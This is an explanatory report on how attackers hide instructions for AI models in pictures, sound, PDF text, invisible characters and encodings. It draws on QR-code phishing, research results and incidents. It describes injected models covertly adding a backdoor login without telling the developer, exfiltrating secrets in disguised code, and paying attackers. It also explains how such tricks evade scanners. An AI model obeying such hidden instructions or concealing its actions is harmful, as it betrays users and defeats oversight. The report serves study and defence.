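Criminals still use pictures to hide things from e-mail filters, but now they usually hide a web address. A QR code is a square pattern that a phone's camera converts into text, most often a link. In QR-code phishing, an e-mail asks the recipient to scan a QR code, perhaps to see a tax form, and the link leads to a fake sign-in page that steals the recipient's password.

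Recipients of image spam had to type in any web address shown in the picture, but a phone reads the address in a QR code and opens it. Microsoft explains that attackers use the codes to exploit the limits of text-based scanning and to move victims to phones that their employers do not manage. These phones may lack the employer's usual protections against malicious websites.

QR codes also make it easier to send every recipient a different picture. In a tax-themed campaign that Microsoft described in 2026, each attached document included the recipient's name, and the address in the QR code included the recipient's e-mail address. No two attachments were the same, so filters could not catch them by matching exact fingerprints. SpamThru had to add a strip of random pixels to make each picture different, but a QR code already looks like random squares, and people cannot tell where it leads by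 looking at it.

Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports 18.7 million QR-code attacks detected in March 2026, up from 7.6 million in January and the highest monthly number in at least a year. The number fell to 8.3 million by June. Microsoft detected about 2.4 billion phishing e-mails in total in June, so if the two counts are comparable, about 0.3% of them contained QR codes, a far smaller share than image spam had at its peak.

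Other measurements also fluctuate rather than grow steadily. The security company Mimecast found more than 1.7 million different malicious QR codes in the six months to March 2025, according to APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025* gives 635,672 for the second quarter of that year and 716,306 for the third. The use of QR codes fell by 9% in the fourth quarter, according to APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Reports*.

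Law enforcement may again explain part of the latest decline. In early March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and several companies disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out ready-made phishing sites. Its share of QR-code campaigns fell from 20% in March to 14% in June. If its campaigns were of average size, Tycoon2FA accounts for about 2.6 million of the 10.4 million drop in monthly attacks. The rest must have come from other groups, or from Tycoon2FA customers who moved elsewhere and sent less.

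Nearly all of these QR codes arrive inside documents. In June 2026, 58% of the attacks that Microsoft detected used PDFs and 40% used Word files. Codes placed directly in the message reached 5% in March and then almost disappeared. SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally* cites a study by the security company Barracuda, which found QR codes leading to phishing sites in 70% of the malicious PDFs it saw in January 2026. The second wave of PDF spam also hid a picture inside a type of document that companies need to accept.

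Some attackers use SVG image files as small web pages. The format stores drawing instructions as text and can also include links and programs. Over three days in February 2026, attackers sent more than 1.2 million messages with SVG files disguised as invoices, pension documents and voice messages. Opening the file started the browser, which loaded a CAPTCHA and then a fake sign-in page. SVG files made up 23% of the malicious attachments that Microsoft detected in July 2025, but only about 7% by the second quarter of 2026.

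APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2025* states that traditional e-mail filtering does not catch malicious QR codes. To check one, a mail service has to convert each page of the attachment into a picture, look for the three large squares at a code's corners, decode the pattern as a phone would, and check the address as it would a typed link. Services evidently do this now, since Microsoft could hardly know how many campaigns led to Tycoon2FA's sites without decoding the addresses.

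Distorting a QR code helps an attacker less than distorting text did in image spam, because the recipient also needs software to read the code. Distortion severe enough to defeat the filter's decoder may defeat the phone's as well. The attacker can instead hide the page that the code links to. Microsoft reports that many phishing sites show a CAPTCHA first, so a program that follows the link may not reach the fake sign-in page that a person sees after solving it.

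## Instructions hidden in images, audio, documents and encodings

An image spammer needed a picture that people could read but software could not. Someone who plants instructions for a language model needs the model to read them, while the people involved don't need to see them and may stop the attack if they do.

Spammers could tilt, speckle and recolour their text only as far as customers would still read it. Hidden instructions aimed at a model don't have to be readable by people, so an attacker can print them in white on white, place them outside the visible part of a page or encode them as numbers, as long as the model can still recover them.

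How far an attacker can disguise instructions now depends on what the model can read, so attackers gain more options as models improve. A model that can read faint print, crooked text and unusual encodings for its users can also read instructions that an attacker has hidden in those forms.

Image spam went to a filter and a recipient. Content with hidden instructions usually goes to a person and a model, and often also to a scanner, meaning any program that checks content before the model acts on it. The table shows what each of them gets.

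| Channel | Person | Scanner | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a picture | Readable text, faint text or a picture that looks blank | No words unless it runs OCR, and perhaps none then | The words, if they stand out enough |
| Text that appears after resizing | An ordinary picture | The full-size picture, without the text | The smaller picture, with the text |
| Altered pixels | An ordinary or slightly grainy picture | No words, even with OCR | Visual features that act like an instruction |
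| Speech or altered sound | Spoken words, or an ordinary recording | No words unless it has a transcript | The sound itself or a transcript |
| Hidden document text | The printed page | The hidden text, if it reads the file's text | The hidden text along with the visible text |
| Invisible characters | Nothing unusual | Characters that it may ignore or misread | Characters that it may be able to decode |
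| Encoded text | A meaningless string, or nothing | The same string | A string that it may be able to decode |

### Text in a picture

In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how faint an instruction can become before the attack fails. They added text to photographs of everyday scenes and sent them to GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The text told the model to ignore the photograph and output a fixed phrase. An attempt succeeded if the model output the phrase instead of describing the scene.

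The attack succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time when written in bright purple letters, depending on which of 12 wordings it used. The eight best wordings were then tested in much smaller letters. Average success was 38% at the largest of these small sizes and zero at a third of that size.

The experiments also included text in colours close to the background. When every pixel of the text blended into the photograph, the attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. Matching each letter's colour to the area just behind it gave a success rate of up to 25%. Using a single colour for all the text, slightly brighter than its surroundings, gave 41%, and adapting the wording to the contents of the photograph raised this to 64%.

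An attack of this kind works only if the model recovers the instruction and then follows it. The standard wording succeeded every time in bright letters, so most of its failures in faint letters probably occurred because the model couldn't read it. But the adapted wording helped without any change in colour or position, so legibility was not the only factor.

The 64% figure is a poor guide to the risk for current systems. Nagaraja and colleagues attacked only GPT-4-turbo, which much stronger models have since replaced. They also sent each photograph without text, so the hidden instruction didn't have to compete with a user's request. They call the hidden text nearly invisible but don't report testing whether people noticed it.

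In a July 2026 demonstration with newer models and a realistic task, the AI security company DeepKeep put a picture with hidden instructions in a public code repository, where a model would come across it while working for a developer. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, describes one test in which the developer asked for a simple information page. The model also built a member login system with administrator credentials, which gave the attacker full access to the site, and did not tell the developer.

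DeepKeep hid the text in two ways. In one picture, the text was white or nearly white on a white background, so the picture looked empty to a person. In the other, the text was skewed or distorted so that OCR software failed on it but the model could still read it. Spammers used this second method in 2006, but their intended reader was a customer rather than a model. A person who opened the second picture might well notice the text, but developers rarely look through all the pictures in a repository.

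Antipov (2026) reports in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 all obeyed both versions, although they would have refused the same commands as typed text. Davison adds that success varied between models. Neither account gives rates, so the models may have obeyed nearly every time or only occasionally. DeepKeep has an interest in the result because it sells protection against such attacks.

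Attackers can also divide the text among several images, as spammers did when they cut their pictures into pieces. *Multimodal prompt injection* gives the example of FigStep, a method in which a user puts a forbidden request in a picture to get an answer the model would refuse if the request were typed. OpenAI responded with a detector that ran OCR on pictures and applied its usual content filters to the text. The FigStep researchers then split the request across several smaller pictures, so the detector read only fragments, while the model combined them. Here the user is the attacker, but someone planting instructions for another person's model could divide the text in the same way.

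### A picture that nobody opens

The text doesn't have to be faint if people have no reason to look at the picture. The ASSET Research Group relied on this in Ghostcommit, an attack on AI agents that write software. Developers usually review a proposed change before adding it to a project, and many now have an AI tool review it too.

Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images* reports that researchers first wrote an instruction in plain text telling an AI agent to copy a file of passwords and other secrets. Two AI reviewers immediately flagged it as a serious problem. The researchers then moved the instruction into a PNG image and added a harmless-looking text file that referred the agent to it, which left little in the text for a reviewer to object to.

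Later, during an ordinary task, the agent read the picture, collected the secrets and wrote them into the program's code in disguised form, where the attacker could retrieve them. This second step also used modality shifting, since a scanner that searches code for passwords would not detect the disguised secrets.

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports that the attack's success depended more on the coding tool than on the model inside it. The same Claude Sonnet model read the image and leaked the secrets in two tools, Cursor and Antigravity. In Anthropic's tool, Claude Code, it read the same instruction and refused, stating that it would be wrong to send out secrets. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried.

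Sonnet evidently could read the picture in all three tools, so the difference lay in what it did next. A coding tool decides which files the model loads, which ones it presents as trusted project rules and what warnings it gives. A success rate for "Claude Sonnet" would therefore mean little without the name of the tool.

### Text on a screen

Some agents operate a computer through screenshots, so they receive every web page, message and pop-up as an image. An attacker who can put instructions on the screen doesn't need to hide them unless someone is watching the agent work, and even then they only have to look like part of the page.

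*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 306 cases on imitations of five kinds of online service, with a malicious instruction in the visible content of each page. Agents that controlled a whole computer followed the instruction in up to 51% of cases on a single service, and agents that controlled only a browser did so in up to 100%. The agents date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

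A larger contest produced much lower rates. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, offered $40,000 in prizes to people who could get an AI agent to follow instructions planted in material it read. Over three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

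The two results are not directly comparable. Gray Swan used a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it from the user. Its contest also included e-mail assistants, shopping bots and coding agents as well as agents that use a screen. The low rate per attempt can still leave a high overall risk, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance, 100 attempts would give at least one success about 95% of the time.

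### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

Many services shrink large pictures to save computation before passing them to a model. The user sees the original while the model gets the smaller version, and an attacker can make the two show different things.

In the simplest kind of resizing, the software keeps only one pixel from each block. If a picture shrinks from 4,000 by 4,000 pixels to 1,000 by 1,000, one pixel in 16 is kept. An attacker who knows which pixels will be kept can use them to draw an instruction and leave the other 15 in every block unchanged. At full size the altered pixels are scattered among ordinary ones and are hard to notice, but they make up the entire small version. More elaborate resizing methods compute each new pixel as a weighted average of several old ones, so the attacker has to adjust the old pixels until the averages form the instruction.

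The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack in 2025 on several products that use Google's Gemini models. In one demonstration, text that appeared only after the image was resized led Gemini's command-line tool to send a user's calendar data to an outside address. The configuration allowed the tool to do this without the user's approval.

As with animated image spam, a scanner can find the text if it processes the picture the same way the recipient's software does. For a resized picture, the scanner needs the exact resizing method and final size, which differ between services.

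### Pixel changes that contain no text

A picture can also carry an instruction without containing any letters. A vision-language model first converts the picture into a list of numbers, called features, that represent the picture's content. An attacker looks for small pixel changes that make these numbers resemble those of a different picture or of a piece of text.

Small changes can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. As a simplification, suppose that a feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. If the attacker may change every value by at most ε, the largest change he can make to the feature is

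ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃| + …).

An attacker can increase a feature's value by raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. Random noise of the same strength raises the feature at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of its effect cancels out. Even a small colour picture, 224 pixels wide and high, has about 150,000 values to adjust. A change that looks like faint grain to a person can therefore register as something quite different in the model.

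The attacker needs the model's internal weights to find the right changes. Companies keep the weights of most commercial models secret, so attackers usually compute the changes on a model with public weights and hope they also work on the target.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, tested how well such changes carry over. A user asks a question about a picture, and the attacker wants the model to answer a different question about a different picture. In one test, the model was supposed to respond as if the user had asked which animal was in a picture of a sheep. The pixel values changed by at most 16 steps on average, on a scale from 0 to 255.

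When the attackers computed the changes on the same model they attacked, they succeeded 99% of the time. On six other models, they succeeded an average of 66% of the time across three collections of pictures. The attack worked about 75% of the time on five of these models, which were versions of systems from 2023, but only 13% to 29% of the time on the newest, Qwen2.5-VL from 2025.

Even these figures come from conditions that favour the attacker. For each target, Yang and colleagues report the result from whichever public model worked best, which a real attacker would not know in advance. For Qwen2.5-VL, the best was its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, which gave 21% on one of the three collections, while the other public models gave 9% to 11%. Yang and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the user's question, but someone who leaves a picture on a website usually won't know it.

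Commercial models are also vulnerable. In *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined pixel changes with very faint text, changing no pixel by more than 16 steps in total. In one task, the user asked for a caption and the attacker wanted the model to give a particular sentence instead, such as a recommendation to search for something. In the other, the user asked a multiple-choice question and the attacker wanted the model to answer "None of the above" every time.

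| Model | Captions, 100 pictures | Captions, 1,000 pictures | Questions, 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 65% | 82% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 73% | 79% |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | – | 2% |

The caption results are probably too high. Ding and colleagues had a language model rate from 0 to 1 how closely each response matched the attacker's sentence, and counted any rating above 0.3 as a success. On GPT-5 the average rating over 100 pictures was 0.25, so many of the successes must have been partial matches. A caption that merely mentioned the hidden words might have passed.

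The results for questions are more convincing. On GPT-5, the average rating was 0.576 and the success rate was 58%, so nearly every success must have been an almost exact match. The attack therefore controls what some commercial models answer, at least when the attacker wants a short, fixed reply.

The faint text contributed less than the pixel changes. Removing it lowered success with captions on GPT-4o from 74% to 54%. The text by itself had little influence unless the user asked about text in the picture. Claude 4.5 resisted nearly all attempts, but the test doesn't show whether it failed to detect the instruction or detected and ignored it.

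It is also hard to say how visible such changes are, because standard measures of similarity show how much a picture has changed, not whether a person would notice. Yang and colleagues used several such measures to compare altered pictures with the originals. On one, their pictures scored between 71 and 73 out of 100, whereas an attack that wrote readable text on the picture scored 98 or more. The readable text scored higher because it affected fewer pixels, although anyone could see it.

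Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA demonstrated a visible alternative that also gives OCR no text to read. They arranged small pictures as a rebus, a puzzle in which pictures stand for words, and models worked out the command and followed it. A person can see the pictures but may not realise that they form an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to calculate pixel changes.

### Speech and altered sound

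An instruction can reach a model as ordinary speech, for example in a voicemail or a video's soundtrack. A scanner that checks only typed text will miss it, even though anyone who listens will hear it. tianpan.co's *Prompt Injection in Multimodal Inputs* (2026) describes a variant that combines a harmless typed message with an audio clip containing the real request.

Attackers can also hide an instruction in a recording by changing the sound slightly, much as they would change the pixels of a picture. The recording sounds normal to listeners, but speech-recognition software transcribes it as a phrase the attackers chose. According to tianpan.co, audio is the least studied channel, but researchers have used such recordings against commercial speech recognition, including software in voice assistants.

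In an early test, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner altered recordings so that DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recognition program, transcribed a hidden phrase. They succeeded with every recording they tried, and the altered versions sounded almost the same as the originals. They had full access to the program's weights and gave it the sound files directly. The effect disappeared when they played the recordings through a loudspeaker, which would protect a voice assistant in a living room better than a service that accepts uploaded files. They tested only transcription, so their result doesn't show how often a language model would obey the hidden phrase.

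If a service transcribes a recording and gives the transcript to a language model, a text scanner can check the transcript first and will find the attacker's phrase there. If the model takes in sound directly, there may be no transcript to check. The scanner could make its own transcript, but an alteration designed for one program may have no effect on another, so that transcript might contain only the harmless words that a person hears.

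Unlike the MP3 spammers of 2007, an attacker who targets a model can leave the part for human listeners perfectly clear.

### A document with two versions of its text

A PDF file contains instructions for drawing the page and, usually, text that software can extract for searching or reading aloud to blind people. This text need not match what appears on the page. PDF spammers began keeping their message out of the extractable text, while someone targeting a model can add extractable text that never appears on the page.

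Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tried this with an algebra quiz. He made two PDFs that looked identical, each with five problems and an optional challenge, but one also contained hidden additions. Some were addressed to an AI, such as requests to identify itself and to repeat a phrase connected with the film *The Shining*. Another was a sixth algebra problem.

Howard gave both files to Claude and to OpenAI's Codex and asked for a complete answer sheet. With the ordinary file, both solved the five problems and the challenge. With the altered file, both also solved the sixth problem but ignored the other hidden requests. Claude noted that the sixth problem was not on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to an AI as content rather than instructions, and then solved the problem.

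The assistants seem to have recognised the hidden text that looked like an attack and accepted the part that looked like homework. This case is hard to handle with any rule about conflicting instructions, because a sixth problem adds to the request to complete the quiz without contradicting it. The extra work was harmless here, but an attacker could enlarge a task just as unobtrusively, for instance by adding a payment to a list of invoices.

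Howard ran each assistant once on each file, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens. But the control file makes it very likely that the hidden text caused the extra answer.

### Invisible characters and encoded text

Typed text can hide a message too. Some of the characters a computer can store have no visible shape. Software uses them for tasks such as marking where a line may break or controlling how neighbouring letters join in some scripts. An attacker can put them inside a suspicious word so that a scanner no longer matches it, though the word looks the same on screen. Spammers used to break up words in HTML for the same reason. An attacker can also write an entire message in invisible characters by using different ones as the letters of a code.

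Encoding leaves text visible but makes it unrecognisable. Base64, a common encoding, rewrites every three bytes of data as four printable characters, so "hello" becomes "aGVsbG8=". A person sees gibberish, and a scanner that checks words against a list finds no matches. The scanner can't treat every such string as suspicious, because mail programs use Base64 to send attachments. Language models are trained on a lot of Base64 and can often decode it without other software.

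In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, Sinha and Chavan hid a message in lists of decimal numbers. The text was reassembled only as fragments of telemetry, the routine readings that machines send out. A detector that caught the message in plain English missed it in this form. They made 14,400 attempts on three commercial models. The strongest text defence in their main tests combined a classifier trained to recognise prompt injections with one that weighs words by how often they occur, but the number-based version still succeeded against it 94.3% of the time.

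Adding a second, more modern classifier did not solve the problem, because it looked for the attack in the text, much as naive Bayes had with image spam.

### Attacks found in use

Everything described so far came from researchers or companies testing what was possible. Reports of criminals using hidden instructions are more recent, and they describe simpler methods.

In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing e-mails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters that check a sender's reputation. It had a password-protected attachment, which is hard for security software to inspect, and included the password in the message.

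The e-mail also contained instructions that the recipient could not see. If the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant might describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. The attacker could therefore use the assistant to make an ordinary phishing e-mail more persuasive, even if the assistant could not send money or open files.

Barracuda listed four common ways of hiding such instructions: HTML comments, text that the page's styling makes invisible, Base64 and zero-width characters. It also described an invoice e-mail with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a false priority task, changing a supplier's payment details, and a job application with hidden instructions for a screening program to give the candidate full marks. Barracuda did not report how widespread the phishing campaign was or how many assistants followed the instructions.

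Another security company, Zscaler, found two campaigns on the web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes one in which a website posed as the documentation for a programming library. Text outside the visible area told AI agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error and guided them through paying the attacker in cryptocurrency. The other website imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and told agents to treat it as the real one. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search results so that agents were more likely to find them.

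Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent with 26 models. Four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. These tests show that the pages could work, but not whether the attackers earned anything from them.

None of the attacks in these reports used a picture or a sound. The criminals hid typed text from people with a line or two of HTML, and the model received it as ordinary text. Spammers also began with typed text, and moved to pictures when filters made typed spam less profitable. Criminals who target AI assistants may not have needed to switch yet, although attacks through pictures could be harder to find and so be missing from the reports.

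## Whether text-trained instruction hierarchies cover other channels

Criminals who plant hidden typed text are using the channel that instruction-hierarchy training covers best. There are good reasons to expect the learned ranking of instructions to fail if attackers switch to pictures or sound, but there is also evidence that models are less inclined to follow instructions in pictures than typed ones.

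### From typed examples to a possible failure

Instruction hierarchies may fail in other channels because models learn the ranking from typed examples of conflicting instructions, among which pictures, sound and encodings were rare or absent. A behaviour learned from one kind of input may not extend to another, so a model that ignores a typed instruction on a web page might obey the same instruction in a picture.

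The first step is true of most published work, including the training by Wallace and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues. The second is harder to check for commercial models, because developers seldom publish their training data. A company that sells screen-reading agents has good reason to train them on conflicting instructions in screenshots, so its newest models may have been trained on many examples.

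The third step comes from research on jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get an answer that developers trained the model to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) explain in *Jailbroken* that a model first learns to predict text from a huge and varied collection in pretraining, then goes through safety training on a smaller, less varied set of examples. The model therefore has abilities that safety training never covered, and it may answer a request that relies on one of them instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization.

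Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, refused to say what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, but answered when the question was encoded in Base64. GPT-4 also produced forbidden material this way. They reason that the models learned Base64 in pretraining, while safety training probably contained no inputs that unnatural. They inferred this from the models' behaviour, without seeing the companies' training data.

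They also describe a second kind of failure, competing objectives, which doesn't depend on the channel. For example, a user might demand that the answer begin with a cheerful agreement, which makes a refusal unlikely to follow. An attack through a picture can use this trick too, so its success doesn't prove that the training failed because of the picture.

*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a later survey of jailbreaks, extends the idea of mismatched generalization to models that accept images. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies it to combined attacks, proposing that attacks that fail separately can succeed together because the combination takes the request further from anything in safety training. For instance, an attacker could put a request in a picture and mirror the text.

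Wei and colleagues warned that the mismatch could get worse as models grow unless developers also broaden safety training. But the ranking might carry over to pictures better than Base64 suggests. Wallace and colleagues' training helped against kinds of typed attack that it had not included. A vision-language model also processes pictures and typed words in the same network, which may represent a sentence in a picture much as it would a typed one.

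The argument also depends on a model's tendency to follow instructions carrying over to pictures more fully than its ranking of instructions by priority. Wei and colleagues looked for inputs with a similar gap, where a model still follows instructions but its safety training no longer applies. If both the tendency and the ranking are weaker for pictures, attacks through pictures could succeed less often than typed ones.

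### Training on pictured conflicts

Sansoterra and colleagues tested how far the ranking carries over by training models on the same conflicts in different channels. They started with 7,192 typed examples, each pairing a user's request with a rule in the system message, such as "answer in exactly three paragraphs." The request broke the rule in half of the examples and was compatible with it in the rest. A program checked each answer, and reinforcement learning rewarded the model for following the right instruction.

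For an image version, they turned every user request into a picture of clean black text and left the system message typed. A mixed version had equal numbers of typed and pictured requests. They trained two open models, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B, separately on each version. (The numbers give the models' sizes in billions of parameters.)

The training included no harmful requests, but the main tests were made up of them. In the simplest test, the request was readable text in a picture. In the second, the model had to combine a picture with typed text to understand the request. The third used mirrored text, which the model had to reverse. A separate model graded each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

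| Model | Training | Text in a picture | Split between picture and text | Mirrored text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 28.0% | 29.0% | 11.2% |
| 4B | None, with safety prompt | 13.8% | 27.0% | 21.6% |
| 4B | Text | 9.8% | 11.2% | 29.2% |
| 4B | Images | 8.5% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| 4B | Mixed | 0% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 8B | None | 4.2% | 13.2% | 24.3% |
| 8B | None, with safety prompt | 0% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
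| 8B | Text | 0% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
| 8B | Images | 0% | 4.2% | 19.3% |
| 8B | Mixed | 0% | 4.4% | 15.3% |

The trained models also had the safety prompt, a system message telling them to treat instructions in pictures as part of the user's input and to refuse harmful requests even after decoding them. The effect of training is therefore the difference from the untrained model with the same prompt. On readable text in a picture, the 4B model's rate was 28.0% with neither prompt nor training, 13.8% with the prompt alone, and 9.8% with the prompt and text training.

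Split requests show the effect of training more clearly, because the prompt barely affected them. For both model sizes, text training achieved about four-fifths of the reduction that image training did, relative to the prompted model. With the 8B model, the differences between the three kinds of training were not statistically significant. A ranking learned only from typed conflicts carried over to requests that were partly in pictures.

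The training also carried over from pictures to text. On IHEval, a benchmark of typed instructions, the 8B model scored 49.3% when instructions conflicted, with only a short explanation of the hierarchy in its system message. Text training raised this to 68.8% and image training to 60.7%, so training on pictured requests alone gave more than half the benefit of training on typed ones. This suggests that the models learned something about ranking instructions that doesn't depend on the channel.

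Mirrored text is the main exception. After text training, attacks on the 4B model succeeded 29.2% of the time, up from 11.2% for the untrained model. More than half of this increase came with the safety prompt, but text training raised the rate significantly further. Mixed training, which adds pictures, brought the rate down to 8.1%, far below the rate after text training but not significantly below the untrained model's.

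With the 8B model, the safety prompt alone gave the best result on mirrored text, 10.6%, against 15.3% for the best trained version. Part of the reason could be that training made the model better at reading, since a model can't carry out a request it can't read. The prompted model failed to decode 22.8% of the mirrored requests, while the trained versions failed on less than 5%. The table leaves out requests that each model failed to decode, but the prompted model also does best if they are included, with 8.2% against 14.6% after mixed training.

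Mixed training made both full refusals and full compliance more common in the 8B model, and the average grade hardly changed. The trained model refused outright about 30% of the mirrored requests it decoded, compared with 10% for the prompted model.

Sansoterra and colleagues also trained the 4B model only on pictured requests that agreed with the system message. After this training, attacks with readable text never succeeded, but attacks with split requests still succeeded 22.6% of the time and those with mirrored text 24.2%. To resist these harder attacks, the model needed examples in which it had to disregard the pictured request.

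Even a model that recognises a conflict may resolve it wrongly. After mixed training, the 8B model considered how the user's request related to the system message in all 500 split requests, but still complied fully with 4.4% of them. In one case, it worked out that the user wanted help with deceptive product photographs and recalled the rule against harmful requests, but judged the request acceptable because the user had said it was for a game.

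The exact rates are less reliable than the order of the results. People who checked 100 answers agreed with the grading model on 80. The model had missed 12 of the 43 answers they considered unsafe. The untrained 8B model complied with 13.2% of split requests in the main test but with 29% to 31% in three later runs. After mixed training, the rate stayed between 4% and 5%.

These results also concern a different situation from third-party prompt injection. In all three tests the attacker is the user, and the model has to put the system message above the user's request. With a hostile picture on a website, the user's request is innocent, and the model has to distinguish it from the instruction in the picture. The training examples had only system messages and user requests, and the safety prompt told the models to treat instructions in pictures as the user's, which would give a hostile website's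 picture more authority than it should have.

### Models that prefer typed instructions

In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) approached the same question from the attacker's point of view, asking whether an instruction works better as typed text or as a picture. They wrote 21 pairs of harmless instructions that a model can't follow together, such as to reply "HELLO" and to reply "GOODBYE". Given only one instruction, the six vision-language models they tested followed it nearly every time, whether it was typed or pictured.

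The results changed when the models received one instruction as text and the other as a picture. Every model followed the typed instruction more often, Claude Haiku 4.5 by a factor of about 2 and Kimi-K2.6 by a factor of about 300. With 420 attempts per model, a ratio of 300 means that Kimi-K2.6 followed the pictured instruction only about once, so its exact ratio is uncertain, although it clearly favoured text.

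Zhang and colleagues call this difference the modality gap. They attribute it to developers teaching models to follow instructions almost entirely through typed examples. In training, models usually learn to describe pictures or answer questions about them, and to transcribe speech. A model can therefore learn to read an instruction in a picture accurately without learning to follow it.

The gap also appears with sound. Zhang and colleagues took documents with injected instructions to use a tool, such as one that transfers money, and gave them to two models as typed text or synthetic speech. Attacks on GPT-Audio-Mini succeeded 27.3% of the time when typed and 1.3% when spoken. For Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, the rates were 50.5% and 15.8%. Both models could still answer most questions about the spoken documents. The Qwen service rejected one of the seven typed attack wordings before it reached the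 model, so the real gap for Qwen is probably larger.

To find the source of the gap, Zhang and colleagues compared four base models, which were pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions, with the instruction-tuned versions that their developers released. The table shows how often injected instructions succeeded.

| Model | Typed, base | Typed, tuned | Pictured, base | Pictured, tuned |
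|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% | 26.2% | 0% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 69.0% | 0% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% | 57.1% | 2.4% | 4.8% |

Instruction tuning widened the gap in all four models. In Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-1B, most or nearly all of the gap appeared with tuning. The larger InternVL model already had a 48-point gap, which tuning increased to 52, and the smallest Qwen model had about two-thirds of its final gap before tuning.

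Zhang and colleagues say the comparison shows only a correlation, because the tuned models differ from the base models in everything their developers did after pretraining. Base models may also be worse at producing valid tool requests, which would keep both their rates low. All the percentages are multiples of 1/42, so a difference of 2.4 points is probably a single case.

A training experiment is better evidence because it changed the models directly. Zhang and colleagues turned 12,379 harmless prompts, none of which involved an attack, into pictures and trained three open models to answer them. Afterwards, injected instructions in pictures succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often.

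Better vision probably doesn't explain the increase, because Zhang and colleagues left the part of each model that processes images unchanged. But they did not train comparison models on the same prompts in typed form, or test typed attacks after the training. The models might have become more likely to follow instructions in general, in which case the increase would be weaker evidence about pictures specifically.

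### Obeying a channel and discounting it

Sansoterra and colleagues found that text-only training protects models imperfectly against instructions in pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to ignore those instructions in favour of typed ones. They suggest that the two findings are compatible because refusing a harmful request and following an instruction are different behaviours, and both can be weaker when the text is in a picture.

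A simple calculation helps to show how. Suppose the model can read the instruction. Let its readiness be the share of instructions in a channel that it would obey if nothing outranked them, and let its discounting be the share of those that it sets aside because they come from a low-ranked source. Then

attack success = readiness × (1 − discounting).

The following numbers are invented.

| Channel and training | Readiness | Discounting | Attack success |
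|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Pictures | 20% | 60% | 8% |
| Pictures, after practice at obeying them | 80% | 60% | 32% |
| Pictures, after practice that includes conflicts | 80% | 95% | 4% |

In the first two rows, the model is much worse at discounting instructions in pictures, as the mismatch account predicts. Attacks through pictures still succeed slightly less often, because the model seldom treats a picture as a source of instructions.

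The experiments measure different parts of this calculation. In Zhang and colleagues' test with conflicting instructions, the instructions had equal rank, so discounting played no part and the result reflects readiness. In Sansoterra and colleagues' tests, the user asks the model to work with the picture, so readiness is presumably high. The attack's success then depends mostly on discounting, and for mirrored text also on reading.

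The calculation also suggests that low readiness becomes less of an advantage as the defence against typed attacks improves. If more text training raised discounting to 99% for typed instructions but left pictures unchanged, typed attacks would succeed about 1% of the time and pictured ones 8%, so an attacker would do better with pictures. This could be what happened in DeepKeep's demonstration with commands hidden in pictures, but without success rates it is hard to compare with the controlled tests.

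### What screen-reading agents learn

An agent that operates a computer through screenshots must act on text it sees in images. It has to press the button a page indicates, fill in forms according to their labels and sometimes follow a guide on the screen. Training it to do this probably makes it more likely to obey text in images. Zhang and colleagues expect such training to narrow the modality gap, and their experiment with harmless prompts presented as images supports this.

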